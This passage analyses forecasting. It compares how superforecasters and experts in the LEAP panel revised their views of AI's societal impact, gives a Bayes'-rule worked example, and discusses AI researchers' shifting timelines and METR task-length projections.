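Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's effect on society by 0.39 points on Nate Silver's scale, about twice as much as experts did. This brought their average almost exactly to where the experts' average had been nine months earlier. By the spring of 2026, the two groups gave nearly identical answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be a technology of the century and a 24% chance that it would be a technology of the millennium, while superforecasters gave 34% and 23%.

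The superforecasters' larger revision could come from a different starting belief rather than from anchoring that they have since corrected. Suppose one person gives a 40% chance that AI is progressing rapidly and another gives 70%. Both then see news that is three times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 67% and the second to about 88%. Both have updated correctly, but the first has moved 27 points and the second only 18, because the second was already closer to certainty.

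Frequent revision is generally a sign of good forecasting. *Predicting progress*, a three-year tournament with 520 participants on topics such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations, found that people who recognised the limits of their own knowledge made more accurate forecasts. They also updated more often and were better at judging their own uncertainty. Seeing a variety of other people's predictions did not improve accuracy. If the same holds for LEAP, superforecasters would gain little from copying the experts and more from asking why their own forecasts had been too low.

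AI researchers have made large revisions too. Sarma and colleagues report that in one series of surveys, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Changes this large suggest that the researchers' earlier forecasts were not well founded either, so a big revision by superforecasters does little to distinguish them from the researchers.

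Superforecasters' predictions about quantities that are still growing quickly would be better evidence of learning. On METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, superforecasters expect less of a slowdown than experts do, but their medians still imply that growth will fall to about a third of its recent pace after 2026. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters made the same kind of prediction about spending.
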